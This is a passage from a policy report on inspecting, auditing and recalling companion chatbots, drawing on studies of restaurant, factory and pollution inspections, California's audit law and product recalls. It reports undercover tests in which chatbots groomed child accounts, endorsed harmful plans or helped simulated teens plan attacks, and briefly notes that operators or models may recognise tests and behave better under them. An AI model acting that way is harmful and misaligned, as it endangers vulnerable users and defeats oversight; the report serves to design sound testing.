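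Neither effect is huge in absolute terms. In Los Angeles, it was about one extra major critical violation in every 36 inspections. In Las Vegas, the extra demerits equaled about two more major violations in every five inspections. But these restaurants had little warning and could change only what staff could clean, move or remember in that time. A chatbot operator with a few hours' notice could change the instructions its chatbot follows in every conversation.

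### When an announced visit helps

A study from Minneapolis seems to support the opposite conclusion. In 2002 the city began giving restaurants an announced inspection followed by an unannounced one. At the start of the announced visit, the inspector interviewed the person in charge at length about the kitchen's particular hazards. *Beneficial Effects of Implementing an Announced Restaurant Inspection Program*, by Reske, Jenkins and colleagues, analysed 1,314 inspections from before and after the change.

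Restaurants did better in two critical categories on the surprise inspection that followed an announced one. The share with a violation for poor knowledge of food safety fell from 43% to 30%, and the share that failed to prevent cross-contamination fell from 20% to 9%. Restaurants that had no announced visit showed no significant improvement in either category.

The evidence for announced visits is weaker than those figures suggest. The city did not assign restaurants to the visits at random, and those that received one started with more violations in several categories, so some might have improved without it. Five other critical categories, including keeping food cold, showed no significant improvement. Complaints of foodborne illness also rose, from 14.6 to 24.9 per 1,000 restaurant-months. Reske and colleagues suggest that better relations with inspectors may have encouraged reporting,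 and that larger restaurants attract more complaints because they serve more people. Size could explain why these restaurants had more complaints than others, but it is less convincing as an explanation for the increase after the visits.

The studies are compatible because they measured different things. Makofske measured how many violations inspectors miss when a kitchen has warning. Reske and colleagues used unannounced inspections to measure whether a conversation with an inspector improves a kitchen later. During the announced visits, the median number of critical violations was two, compared with four at the surprise inspections before them. Reske and colleagues attribute the lower number to a greater emphasis on education than on enforcement, though the restaurants had also had time to prepare.

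A chatbot regulator could use both methods. In an announced meeting, it could examine an operator's records, question its safety staff and explain what they should fix. Its testers should give no warning, so that they see what users experience.

### Surprise visits to foreign factories

The FDA has usually inspected American drug factories without notice but given foreign ones weeks of warning. In March 2022 it began a pilot of unannounced inspections in India and China. The pilot compares these with announced inspections, according to *Drug Safety* (2024), a report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Factories in the unannounced group get at most 72 hours' notice, and sometimes less than an hour, while those in the announced group get at least eight weeks.

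By May 2024, the FDA had begun 94 unannounced inspections in India and 16 in China. It planned to complete about 250 unannounced and 250 preannounced inspections across both countries, and officials expected the final evaluation to take several years. Unannounced visits required more staff because the agency sent two investigators on each one for safety, whereas most earlier inspections needed only one. Without advance contact, one team traveled to a factory that had gone out of business.

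In May 2025 the FDA announced that it would expand unannounced inspections abroad. It said it found serious deficiencies more than twice as often in foreign inspections as in domestic ones, even though the foreign firms had advance notice. Inspectors can therefore still find serious problems when firms know they are coming. The comparison does not show how much firms hide when they have notice, because foreign and domestic factories may differ in many other ways. The pilot should give a better answer, since it compares factories within the same two countries.

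The FDA made more unannounced drug inspections in India and China in the 2026 fiscal year than in the year before, according to RAPS's *FDA unannounced foreign inspections in China and India increased in FY 2026*. But Waldman and Roberts (2025), in *Foreign Food Safety Inspections Hit Historic Low After Trump Cuts*, found that the agency made fewer foreign food inspections in 2025 than in any year since 2011 except during the pandemic. About two dozen current and former FDA officials blamed staff cuts, which can also limit an agency's ability to use its legal power to inspect unannounced.

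### Whether public grades prevent illness

The grades in Los Angeles restaurant windows began with an undercover investigation. In November 1997 a local television station used hidden cameras to show filthy kitchens, and a month later the county's supervisors voted to make restaurants display their inspection results.

*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that the grades raised inspection scores by about 5%. Restaurants with an A earned about 5% more revenue than those with a B, whereas before the grades revenue had not responded to hygiene scores. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20% compared with the rest of California, a figure that officials and commentators in many other places cited when they argued for grades of their own.

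The hospital finding has not held up well. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, reproduced it with the original method and then collected data over a much longer period. They found that the grades began shortly after a huge salmonella outbreak in Southern California, apparently caused mainly by contaminated eggs from one large ranch. Illness was already falling as the outbreak ended. In 1998 the salmonella rate fell by 20% in Los Angeles County and by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which had no grades.

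Ho and colleagues then applied the original method to other Southern California counties, as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998, and found similar "effects". When they compared Los Angeles directly with those counties and corrected a flaw in the statistical model, the benefit disappeared.

Jin and Leslie (2019) replied in the same journal, under the same title as the critique, *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. They defend the fall relative to central and northern California but concede that it is insignificant relative to the rest of Southern California. They suggest that the Los Angeles grades may have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. Ho and colleagues had tested for such spillovers and found no significant sign of them, and the egg outbreak is a simpler explanation.

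Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, but the dispute over the hospital data makes it harder to know how much of the rise in scores came from cleaner kitchens. Jin and Leslie had recognised that scores might rise because inspectors became more lenient once a bad grade could hurt a business, and they used the hospital data to argue that kitchens had really become cleaner.

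Other research on whether inspection scores predict illness is also mixed. Reske and colleagues cite a study from the Seattle area in which scores predicted outbreaks and one from Miami-Dade County in which they did not. They also describe an Alabama restaurant that passed an inspection two days before an outbreak. A public grade for chatbots might therefore push operators to improve whatever the testers score without making users safer. If a state introduced grades, researchers should compare its hospital admissions for self-harm over many years with those in similar states, not just with its own admissions before the change.

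### Undercover tests of chatbots

Nobody inspects chatbots the way health departments inspect kitchens, so most undercover tests have come from campaign groups, journalists and academics. The largest published test of Character.AI with children's accounts came from two American advocacy groups, ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative, in September 2025. Adults using accounts registered to children aged 13 to 17 spent 50 hours talking to 50 characters. They logged 669 harmful interactions, including 296 involving grooming or sexual exploitation and 173 involving emotional manipulation.

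In August 2025 Common Sense Media published a test of Meta AI that it ran with psychiatrists at Stanford. *Fake Friend*, released the same month by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ChatGPT with harmful questions about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs.

Two peer-reviewed studies tested chatbots with simulated teenagers. In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* (2025), the psychiatrist Andrew Clark posed as three troubled teenagers and proposed bad ideas to ten therapy and companion chatbots. In *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (2025), Brewster and colleagues presented chatbots with emergencies involving suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and drug use.

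| Testers | Size of test | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative | 50 hours with 50 Character.AI characters | Harmful interactions | 669, or one every 4.5 minutes |
| Common Sense Media | Nine teenage accounts on Meta AI over two months | Conversations with a suitable crisis response | About 1 in 5 |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 60 questions, each sent 20 times | Harmful replies | 53% of 1,200 |
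| Clark | 60 harmful proposals to 10 chatbots | Proposals the chatbot endorsed | 19 of 60 (32%) |
| Brewster and colleagues | Three emergencies on 25 chatbots | Appropriate responses | 83% for general assistants, 22% for companions |

These results cannot be used to rank the services because each group tested different situations and counted different things. The Character.AI figure is an hourly rate, and one bad conversation could add many interactions to it. It does not measure how likely an ordinary child is to have a harmful conversation, because adults wrote the children's messages and chose which characters to talk to.

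Averages also hide large differences between situations. In Clark's study, nine of the ten chatbots supported a depressed girl's plan to stay in her room for a month, but none supported a teenager's wish to try cocaine. An operator could pass a test about drugs but fail badly on one about isolation, which is a more likely danger for a companion chatbot.

The tests' sponsors also have an interest in the results. ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative campaign for stricter rules on technology companies, so alarming results help them. Character.AI complained that the two groups had not consulted it about their findings. Common Sense Media also lobbies for child-safety laws, although it has worked with OpenAI on a proposed ballot measure. Such interests can influence which scripts testers use and which replies they publicise, but they do not make the replies false. Companies that test their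 own products have the opposite incentive.

Testers could best answer suspicions of selective testing by publishing every transcript, including the harmless ones. They could also include ordinary conversations, such as a teenager asking for help with homework, to show how often a chatbot causes problems when nobody is looking for them.

Several tests also did not reflect how people use chatbots. The Center for Countering Digital Hate sent its 1,200 questions through OpenAI's interface for software developers. That made the questions easy to repeat, but the consumer app may have different instructions and safeguards. Short tests can also make a service look safer than it is. When Common Sense Media and the Stanford psychiatrists tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI later in 2025, the chatbots handled short, explicit statements about suicide better than warning signs scattered through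 a long conversation.

Newer tests cover other dangers. In March 2026, CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate reported that eight of ten leading chatbots regularly helped testers who posed as teenagers planning violent attacks. Also in 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT's parental alerts as families would use them. By then, the Character.AI results applied to an older version of the product, because the company had ended open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025.

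### How to run an unannounced chatbot inspection

Official testers should use accounts that look like those of ordinary users. They would sign up through the public app, on ordinary phones and home internet connections, and pay for a subscription where many users do. They would pose as adults on some accounts and as teenagers on others. Each account would need a few weeks of everyday conversation before the test so that it did not look new. Testers generally need no warrant for this, but many services' terms of use forbid false details, so legislators should protect official testers from being sued or banned for giving them.

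Testers need to be disguised because an operator that recognised them could give them a safer version of the chatbot. Volkswagen did this with diesel cars, using software that reduced emissions only during laboratory tests. The UK AI Security Institute (December 2026) warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that models may also recognise tests.

The Las Vegas results suggest that the first kitchen inspected in a casino alerts the others, so Makofske recommends sending several inspectors to a building at once. A chatbot operator that noticed one test account could similarly correct the fault before testers used the other accounts. To reduce that risk, a regulator could start all its test accounts on the same day.

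Clinicians should help write the scripts and base them on real cases. In one script, a lonely 15-year-old might chat about school for a week, then mention sleeping badly, then stop seeing friends, and only later hint at suicide. Some conversations should last hours, and others should continue over several weeks with the chatbot's memory on. Testers would follow a fixed outline but respond to what the chatbot had just said, as a real teenager would.

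Testers should run each script many times, since the same message can produce a safe reply one day and a dangerous one the next. They should also vary the wording, or an operator could pass by blocking a few phrases. A separate set of harmless conversations would show whether the chatbot had become overcautious, for example by sending someone who complains about an exam to a crisis line.

Every test run must use the live version of the service. Testers should record the date, the app version, the settings and the full transcript. The regulator should later require the operator to state which model and hidden instructions it was using at the time. If the operator updated the service during testing, the regulator would have to report the results for each version separately.

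For scoring, the food inspector's categories are a useful model:

| Finding | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Imminent hazard | The chatbot encourages suicide or explains a method | Tell the operator the same day and require an immediate correction |
| Critical violation | It begins sexual role-play with a child's account | Require a correction within days, then test again |
| Major violation | It gives no crisis contact after a clear statement of intent | Require a correction, then test again within weeks |
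| Lesser lapse | It offers a crisis contact but then changes the subject | Include it in the report and check it at the next routine test |

The regulator should finalize these definitions before testing begins. Two clinicians should independently score each serious transcript without knowing which service produced it, and a third should settle disagreements. Software could sort the rest, provided people check a sample of the conversations it passes as well as those it flags.

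Warning an operator about an imminent hazard would end the surprise, but protecting users in danger matters more. Starting all the test accounts at the same time would limit how much of the test is lost. Afterward, regulators could follow Minneapolis's example by meeting the operator's staff to discuss the causes of any problems, and could then return unannounced with new scripts.

Unlike a restaurant inspection, an undercover test in which someone pretends to be in danger might lead the chatbot operator's reviewers to call the police, or to spend time on an invented teenager while a real one waits. The regulator should therefore arrange in advance for emergency services to recognise its invented users, without telling the operator who they are.

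Undercover tests cannot show whether a real person would have acted on a dangerous reply, and a few months of testing cannot reproduce a relationship with a chatbot that lasts several years.

### How many conversations are enough

A small test can expose a common fault but easily miss a rare one. If a chatbot fails in a third of conversations, as in Clark's study, ten conversations will almost certainly include a failure. If it fails in 1% of them, 50 conversations have only about a 40% chance of including one, so a small test with no failures is weak evidence that the chatbot is safe.

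Suppose the true failure rate is p and testers hold n independent conversations. The chance that they see no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean test, at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

By what statisticians call the rule of three, testers would need about 30,000 conversations without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a chatbot fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000.

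| Conversations with no failures | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures that could still occur per million similar conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 50,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

At half an hour each, 30,000 conversations would take 15,000 hours, or more than seven years of full-time work for one person. One failure among them would raise the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1.6 in 10,000, and testers would then need about 47,000 conversations in total to reach the original target. Software could play the user in most of these conversations, but people would have to check that its messages resembled those of real users.

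The bound also applies only to the kinds of conversation that testers tried. If they divided the 30,000 conversations equally among 30 scripts, the bound of 1 in 10,000 would apply to the average failure rate across the scripts. Each script would have only 1,000 conversations, so its own bound would be 3 in 1,000.

The conversations must be independent too. Thirty thousand messages from 100 long conversations do not count as 30,000 tests, because a chatbot that has begun to encourage a delusion is likely to continue. Conversations on the same account may also resemble one another if the chatbot remembers the user. With m conversations on each account and a correlation of r between their results, the effective number is roughly:

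n / [1 + (m − 1)r]

If testers held ten conversations per account, and results from the same account had a correlation of 0.1, 30,000 conversations would provide about as much information as 15,800 independent ones. When testers study a relationship that lasts for months, they should usually treat the whole account as one test.

A routine inspection could sensibly start with 300 runs of each of the most dangerous scripts, which would give testers a 95% chance of catching any failure that occurs at least 1% of the time. Ten scripts would require 3,000 conversations. The operator's own logs are better for finding rarer failures because they contain far more conversations than any tester could hold.

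Checking whether a correction worked can take more test conversations than finding the fault. If an operator said it had cut a failure rate from 4% to 2%, testers would need about 1,140 conversations each from before and after the change to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

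## Experiments on inspectors and paid auditors

Inspectors often go first to firms they already suspect, so inspected firms can look more dangerous than uninspected ones even when inspections work. Researchers avoid this problem by choosing at random which firms are inspected or which auditor checks them. They have run such experiments on workplaces, factories and restaurant inspectors, but apparently not yet on chatbot operators.

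### Random inspections and workplace injuries

California's workplace-safety agency used to choose some of its inspections at random from employers in hazardous industries. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 workplaces that the agency picked with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked. Relative to the others, injury rates at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4% and the cost of injuries fell by 26%.

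Both estimates are imprecise. The published confidence intervals are evidently on a logarithmic scale, and converted to percentages they run from about 2% to 16% for injury rates and from 8% to 40% for costs. The researchers found no evidence that inspected firms lost jobs or sales or were more likely to close, though a sample of this size could miss a small effect.

The experiment tested an inspection together with everything that followed it, including any fines, so it cannot show which part made workplaces safer. It also did not compare surprise visits with announced ones. Still, it links official visits to fewer injuries, whereas researchers have struggled to link restaurant grades to less foodborne illness.

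A later trial had a similar result. It covered a federal programme that sent inspectors to workplaces with two to four times the average American injury rate, according to Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation. The same three researchers estimated in 2023 that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9%. They calculated that the agency could have prevented about twice as many injuries by better choosing which workplaces to inspect.

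### More inspections, little more compliance

Extra inspections achieved much less in the Indian state of Gujarat. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator on an experiment with 960 industrial plants. They doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group and allocated the extra visits at random. Those plants complied with pollution limits only slightly more often.

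The researchers think the extra visits went to the wrong plants. When inspectors chose for themselves, they visited half of the plants less than once a year, while the plants they expected to be dirtiest might get ten visits. The random inspections found fewer extreme violators. In a simulation based on the experiment, inspections that the regulator targeted cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, though this estimate depends on the researchers' model and is less certain than the experimental result. The researchers also found that the regulator knew too little about which plants were polluting, and that better monitoring would have reduced emissions.

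California's random inspections may have done better partly because the agency drew its sample from hazardous industries. The two studies also measured different outcomes in very different places, so we can't conclude much from the contrast.

A chatbot regulator should aim most of its tests at services that have attracted worrying reports. It should choose the rest at random, to catch unreported problems and estimate how common they are. Just doubling the number of routine tests might achieve little.

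### Two inspectors in the same kitchen

Inspections also depend on what the inspector notices. Daniel Ho, who helped re-examine the Los Angeles restaurant grades, tested this with the health department for Seattle and King County. The department randomly assigned half of its food inspectors to a peer-review programme for about four months, as Ho reports in *Does Peer Review Work?* (2017). Pairs of inspectors visited restaurants together, recorded violations separately and then discussed their differences. They disagreed 60% of the time.

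Ho then examined more than 28,000 inspections that staff had carried out alone. Peer review increased the number of violations they recorded by 17% to 19%, and it seemed to make inspectors more consistent with one another. The experiment did not test whether fewer diners fell ill. A higher count is also not always better, because an inspector can be too strict.

People who score chatbot transcripts would probably disagree at least as often, since it is harder to judge whether a reply encourages dependence than whether a fridge is too warm. A regulator should therefore publish how often two scorers disagree about the same transcript. Without that figure, readers could mistake a difference between scorers for a difference between chatbots.

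### Auditors who need the factory's business

Gujarat has required third-party audits of highly polluting plants since 1996. Auditors visit each plant in three seasons, measure its pollution, and report to both the plant and the regulator. The rules are strict on paper. Audit teams must recertify every two years, no firm may audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator can strike off auditors who file false reports.

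But the plants chose and paid their auditors. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit at a textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement on 473 plants over two years. For about half of the plants, the researchers assigned an auditor at random and paid a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, usually about ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

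The researchers also had the colleges recheck some plants that had stayed in the old system. Auditors at those plants had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. They had placed 73% of their readings for airborne particles just below the limit, but only 19% of the colleges' readings fell in that range.

The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations when the plant was not paying them, so the improvement did not come simply from attracting more honest auditors.

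About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. This modest fall came mostly from cleaner waste water at the dirtiest plants. A few extreme readings influence the estimate, and capping the top 1% of readings shrinks it by almost half. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

Only the worst polluters responded to honest reports, probably because they were the most likely to face a serious penalty. The regulator rarely threatened to close a plant or cut off its power when readings were slightly over the limit, but it took one of those steps in over 70% of cases when readings were more than ten times the limit.

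Duflo and colleagues tested their changes as a package, so their experiment can't show how much random assignment, central payment or rechecking each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped, but all the auditors in the new system became eligible at the same time. Roughly three in ten plants filed no audit in a given year, and the new system did not significantly change that. The two-year experiment may also have been too short to show whether auditors would eventually collude with the people checking them.

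### Two food companies with "superior" ratings

Peanut Corporation of America paid a private auditor, AIB International, to inspect its factory in Blakely, Georgia, and knew when the auditor was coming. In 2008 AIB rated the factory "superior". Later that year, salmonella from the company's peanut products began making people ill across the United States. Officials confirmed more than 700 cases and linked the outbreak to nine deaths. The company had shipped products even after its own tests found salmonella. It went bankrupt, and in 2015 a judge sentenced its former chief executive, Stewart Parnell, to 28 years in prison.

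Nestlé had sent its own auditors to the same factory in 2002, reached a different conclusion, and decided not to buy from the company.

Jensen Farms, a melon grower in Colorado, paid for its audit through PrimusLabs, which hired a subcontractor to do it. In July 2011 the auditor gave the packing house a score of 96% and another "superior" rating, despite recording that the farm washed its melons without a disinfectant. About a week later, people began falling ill with listeria from the farm's cantaloupes, and 33 of them died. The two brothers who owned the farm pleaded guilty to misdemeanours and received probation.

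These cases do not prove that the payments caused the high scores. A poorly trained auditor might have given the same scores for free, and Georgia's state inspectors, who did not depend on Peanut Corporation for business, also failed to stop the company. Nobody knows how many audits on the same terms caught real hazards, because successful audits rarely make the news. But the Gujarat experiment makes it believable that the conflict of interest contributed to the scores. Nestlé's decision is also consistent with this, since its auditors worked for the buyer, which had good reason to avoid contaminated peanuts.

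In 2011, Congress created a stricter FDA programme for auditing some foreign food suppliers. Its auditors must arrive unannounced and tell the agency immediately if they find a serious risk to public health.

### Which audit rules California adopted

Legislators passed Adam's Law (SB 1119) with two versions of its audit section. Which one applies depends on whether AB 1405, a separate bill on AI auditors, takes effect by 1 January 2027. AB 1405 became law on 9 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). It sets no later effective date, so it should take effect on 1 January under California's usual rule, and the second version will apply. Governor Newsom signed AB 1405 together with SB 813, which sets out how outside organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, according to CIO Dive.

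The enacted text on GovBuddy requires large operators that admit children to arrange a first audit by 1 January 2029, or before they launch a companion chatbot if that is later, and another every two years. They also need an audit before releasing a substantial modification, but only if their own risk assessment shows an increased risk to children. An operator can therefore avoid the extra audit by concluding that the risk has not increased.

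The operator must send the Attorney General a summary within 30 business days of receiving an audit. A company officer must confirm that it is accurate, though not under penalty of perjury. The public gets a "high-level summary". The Attorney General can obtain the full report only "for cause", which the law does not define, and the operator may redact trade secrets first. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032.

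The version that will apply is weaker than the one it replaces, which would have prohibited operators from tying an auditor's pay to the results and required the lead auditor to certify the findings under penalty of perjury. That version also contained its own rules on independence.

AB 1405 replaces some of those protections. Registered auditors may not check their own work or have a relationship with the audited company that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They may not assign anyone who held a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months. Certified accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead. However, reasonable payment from the audited company is not, by itself, a prohibited interest under AB 1405.

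Legislators also weakened AB 1405 before passing it. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with an operator for 12 months after auditing it. The final law bars them only while they are working on the audit, so an auditor could approve an operator's safeguards and join its staff immediately afterward.

An operator could also avoid AB 1405's independence rules by hiring an unregistered auditor in 2028. The rules apply to registered auditors, but auditors do not have to register until 1 January 2029, the deadline for the first chatbot audits. Adam's Law would still require an "independent third-party auditor", but it would not define independence. Legislators could close this gap by requiring registration a year earlier.

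SB 1119 was considerably stricter in April 2026, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Judiciary. The bill would have required annual audits, and the Attorney General would have certified the auditors, written the rules on their independence, and received every audit report.

### The audit clause against the evidence

| Feature | Gujarat's usual audits | Gujarat's experiment | California's chatbot audits |
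|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Researchers, at random | The operator |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund, at a fixed rate | The operator |
| What the auditor must examine | Pollution and equipment | Pollution and equipment | Policies, controls and records of safety tests |
| Independent rechecks | Not routine | 20% of readings, unannounced | None required |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Bonus in the second year | None |
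| Who receives the full report | Plant and regulator | Plant and regulator | Operator; Attorney General only for cause |

California has adopted the payment arrangement that produced false reports in Gujarat, without the rechecks that helped to correct them. Its system is also weaker than Gujarat's usual one because Gujarat's regulator received the full reports and its auditors were supposed to measure pollution themselves. A California auditor must describe the tests behind an operator's safeguards, but the law does not require the auditor to talk to the chatbot. An audit could therefore correctly confirm that a company has a crisis protocol but miss that its chatbot ignores indirect hints of suicide.

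Moving from annual audits to one every two years is probably not the most damaging change since April. Extra inspections did little in Gujarat, and a yearly audit by an auditor who defers to the company would mostly produce more paperwork. The longer interval matters for a product that changes as often as a chatbot, but a well-designed audit after each major update would address those changes better than an audit on a fixed annual date.

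Keeping the full report from the Attorney General is a more serious problem. In Gujarat, accurate reports worked because they reached an agency that could punish the worst offenders. California's Attorney General needs a reason to request the full report, but the evidence for that reason is most likely to be in the report itself. The summary must mention material departures from the law, which may be reason enough, but the audited company writes it. Having the auditor send the full report directly to the state would remove this problem, and the state could still keep trade secrets confidential.

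The revenue exemption is also hard to justify on safety grounds. It will probably exempt most apps that sell only companionship, while OpenAI, Google and Meta earn far more than $500 million. Audits cost small companies proportionally more, but Peanut Corporation and Jensen Farms were small businesses too, and a chatbot company can reach millions of people with few employees. A threshold based on the number of children using a service would match the danger more closely.

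Some improvements would not need a new law. AB 1405 lets the Government Operations Agency, which will run the register, adopt further standards on auditors' independence. The agency could use this power to bring back the 12-month wait before an auditor joins a client. Random assignment and a central fund would probably require legislation.

### How far the factory results apply to software

The conflict of interest should be almost the same for chatbots, because an auditor who hopes for repeat business has the same reason to please a chatbot operator as to please a textile mill. Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other sectors, but in every audit market they knew of, the audited company hired the auditor directly.

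Rechecking auditors' work would be harder for chatbots than for pollution. The engineering colleges could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet with the same technology. Chatbot auditors would first need a common set of test conversations and an agreed definition of failure, and even then two honest teams would get slightly different results. Suppose an auditor reports that a chatbot fails in 1% of conversations, and a second team holds 300 more from the same set. If the auditor's figure is right, the second team should expect about three failures, and five would not be unusual. Nine or more would occur by chance only about 0.4% of the time, so that result would justify an investigation.

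An operator might also change its chatbot in the ten days between an audit and a recheck, which would make the two results harder to compare. The operator should keep the audited version available, with its original instructions and settings, so that the second team can test the same product. A separate test of the live service would show whether the audit was already out of date.

Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and several dozen audit firms. California may have only a handful of operators above the revenue threshold, and few auditors who understand both language models and adolescent mental health. Random assignment offers less protection when the same few auditors are repeatedly matched with the same few clients. It could also give an operator an auditor who needs months to learn its systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in complex industries.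 A single three-year term without renewal would give a chatbot auditor time to learn the systems and no reason to please the operator to keep the contract.

With so few operators, researchers could not easily repeat the Gujarat experiment by comparing groups of companies, but they could randomise within each company. The state might choose updates at random for a second check, without telling the auditor in advance, and compare the auditor's reports with the rechecks over several years. That would show whether audits were honest. Testing whether they prevent harm would also require reliable records of harm to users, like the injury records Levine and colleagues had for California's workplaces.

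## What happens when a product is withdrawn

Inspections and audits protect people only if somebody repairs or removes the products that fail. Recalls of household goods often fail because owners never hear about them or ignore them. A chatbot operator can change its product on its own servers without waiting for users to respond, but some users will have become attached to what it changes.

### A treadmill recall from report to remedy

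A company normally has 24 hours to tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission about a hazardous defect, but if the facts are unclear it can usually investigate for up to 10 working days first. Peloton took far longer to report that its Tread+ treadmill could pull children and pets under its rear roller. According to the commission, Peloton began receiving reports of this in December 2018 but did not notify the agency until March 2021. By then it knew of more than 150 incidents, including the death of a child.

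After a company reports a defect, commission staff assess the hazard and negotiate over which units to recall, what to offer owners and how to word the notice. A company that is ready to start a recall within 20 working days can use a faster procedure, in which staff make no formal finding that the product is hazardous. The commission usually must let a company comment before publicly naming its product, which gives the company some leverage.

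When Peloton resisted a recall of its treadmills in April 2021, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission warned the public about them, and Peloton called the warning "inaccurate and misleading". Eighteen days later, Peloton agreed to recall about 125,000 treadmills and offer refunds. If it had kept refusing, the commission would have needed a hearing or a lawsuit to force a recall. In 2023 the commission approved a rear guard as a repair, and Peloton agreed to pay a $19 million penalty, mostly for reporting the hazard late.

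Even after a company agrees to a recall, most of the dangerous products already in consumers' hands go uncorrected. At a 2017 workshop, the commission put the overall correction rate at 65%, but the rate for products consumers already had at only 6%. The overall rate is higher because companies can easily retrieve stock from warehouses and shops. Suppose a company recalls 100,000 heaters, of which 60,000 are unsold. If it retrieves all of those and 6% of the rest, it can report a completion rate of 62% while 37,600 dangerous heaters remain in people's homes.

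Fisher-Price recalled 4.7 million Rock 'n Play infant sleepers in April 2019, after more than 30 deaths. The Consumer Product Safety Commission announced the recall again in January 2023, after at least eight more babies had reportedly died in the sleepers.

### Food and medicines

Food companies usually start a recall themselves, after a test or an outbreak investigation points to particular lots. They tell distributors and shops what to remove, the FDA publishes the notice and classifies the danger, and someone then contacts a sample of shops to check that the food is gone. Since 2011 the FDA has been able to order a recall of seriously hazardous food, but it must first give the company a chance to recall it voluntarily. The FDA issued its first order in 2018, against a seller of kratom products contaminated with salmonella. Shops can be slow to remove recalled products. ByHeart recalled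 all its infant formula in November 2025 during a botulism outbreak, and the FDA found tins still on sale weeks later at branches of several large chains.

The FDA cannot order a recall of most medicines. It can ask a company to withdraw one, and companies generally agree. If a company refuses, the agency must offer it a hearing before cancelling the drug's approval. In October 2020 the FDA proposed cancelling its approval of Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, because a large trial had found no benefit. The process took until April 2023. The health secretary can suspend approval immediately if a drug is an imminent hazard, but has done so only once, with the diabetes drug phenformin in 1977.

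*Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) covers drugs that companies or regulators withdrew in at least one country between 1953 and 2013. The median time from the first report of the adverse reaction to the first withdrawal was six years, and the delay was 15 years or more for a quarter of the drugs. It did not consistently shorten over the decades. Only 43 of the drugs were withdrawn worldwide, and 179 were withdrawn in just one country.

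Some of that delay was unavoidable, because a first report rarely justifies removing a drug that helps other patients. But in 72% of cases the evidence for withdrawal was individual case reports, so regulators often acted without waiting for a trial. If a chatbot regulator took six years, the company would usually have retired the model already. OpenAI, for example, offered GPT-4o in ChatGPT for 21 months.

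Withdrawn medicines sometimes return. In November 2000 Glaxo Wellcome withdrew Lotronex, a treatment for irritable bowel syndrome, after reports of severe bowel complications and several deaths. Patients who had found nothing else that worked campaigned for its return. The FDA allowed it back in 2002 with a lower starting dose and strict limits on who could receive it.

### Cars repaired by software update

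A carmaker must notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration within five working days of deciding that a vehicle has a safety defect. It must then write to owners and repair their cars for free. Many repairs never happen because owners have to visit a garage. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2011 that completion rates had averaged about 65% since 2000.

Connected cars let manufacturers carry out a recall by sending a software update, without the owner doing anything. Bernstein considers this a good model for chatbots and notes that the agency's monitoring rules still apply to such recalls.

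Tesla's experience shows why regulators need to keep monitoring a product after a recall. In December 2023, Tesla recalled more than 2 million cars to add warnings and checks to Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, after the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration concluded that drivers could too easily misuse it. Four months later, the agency opened an investigation into the remedy, citing 20 crashes involving updated cars. It also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse that part.

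The number of products updated is a poor measure of whether a recall by software update succeeded. A chatbot regulator should rerun the test that exposed the fault and compare failure rates before and after the update.

### Replika and the Italian order

Replika, an app from the American company Luka, offers a virtual companion that users can set up as a friend, therapist, romantic partner or mentor. On 2 February 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered Luka to immediately stop processing the personal data of users in Italy. The order relied on the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law. A chatbot cannot reply without processing what people type, so the order effectively withdrew Replika from Italy.

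The Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025*, a later decision in the same case, lists the suspected defects: Replika had no age check, gave replies unsuitable for children and vulnerable people, and did not properly explain its legal grounds for using personal data. Luka blocked access from Italy. It also removed erotic role-play, a paid feature, for users worldwide, although the order covered only people in Italy.

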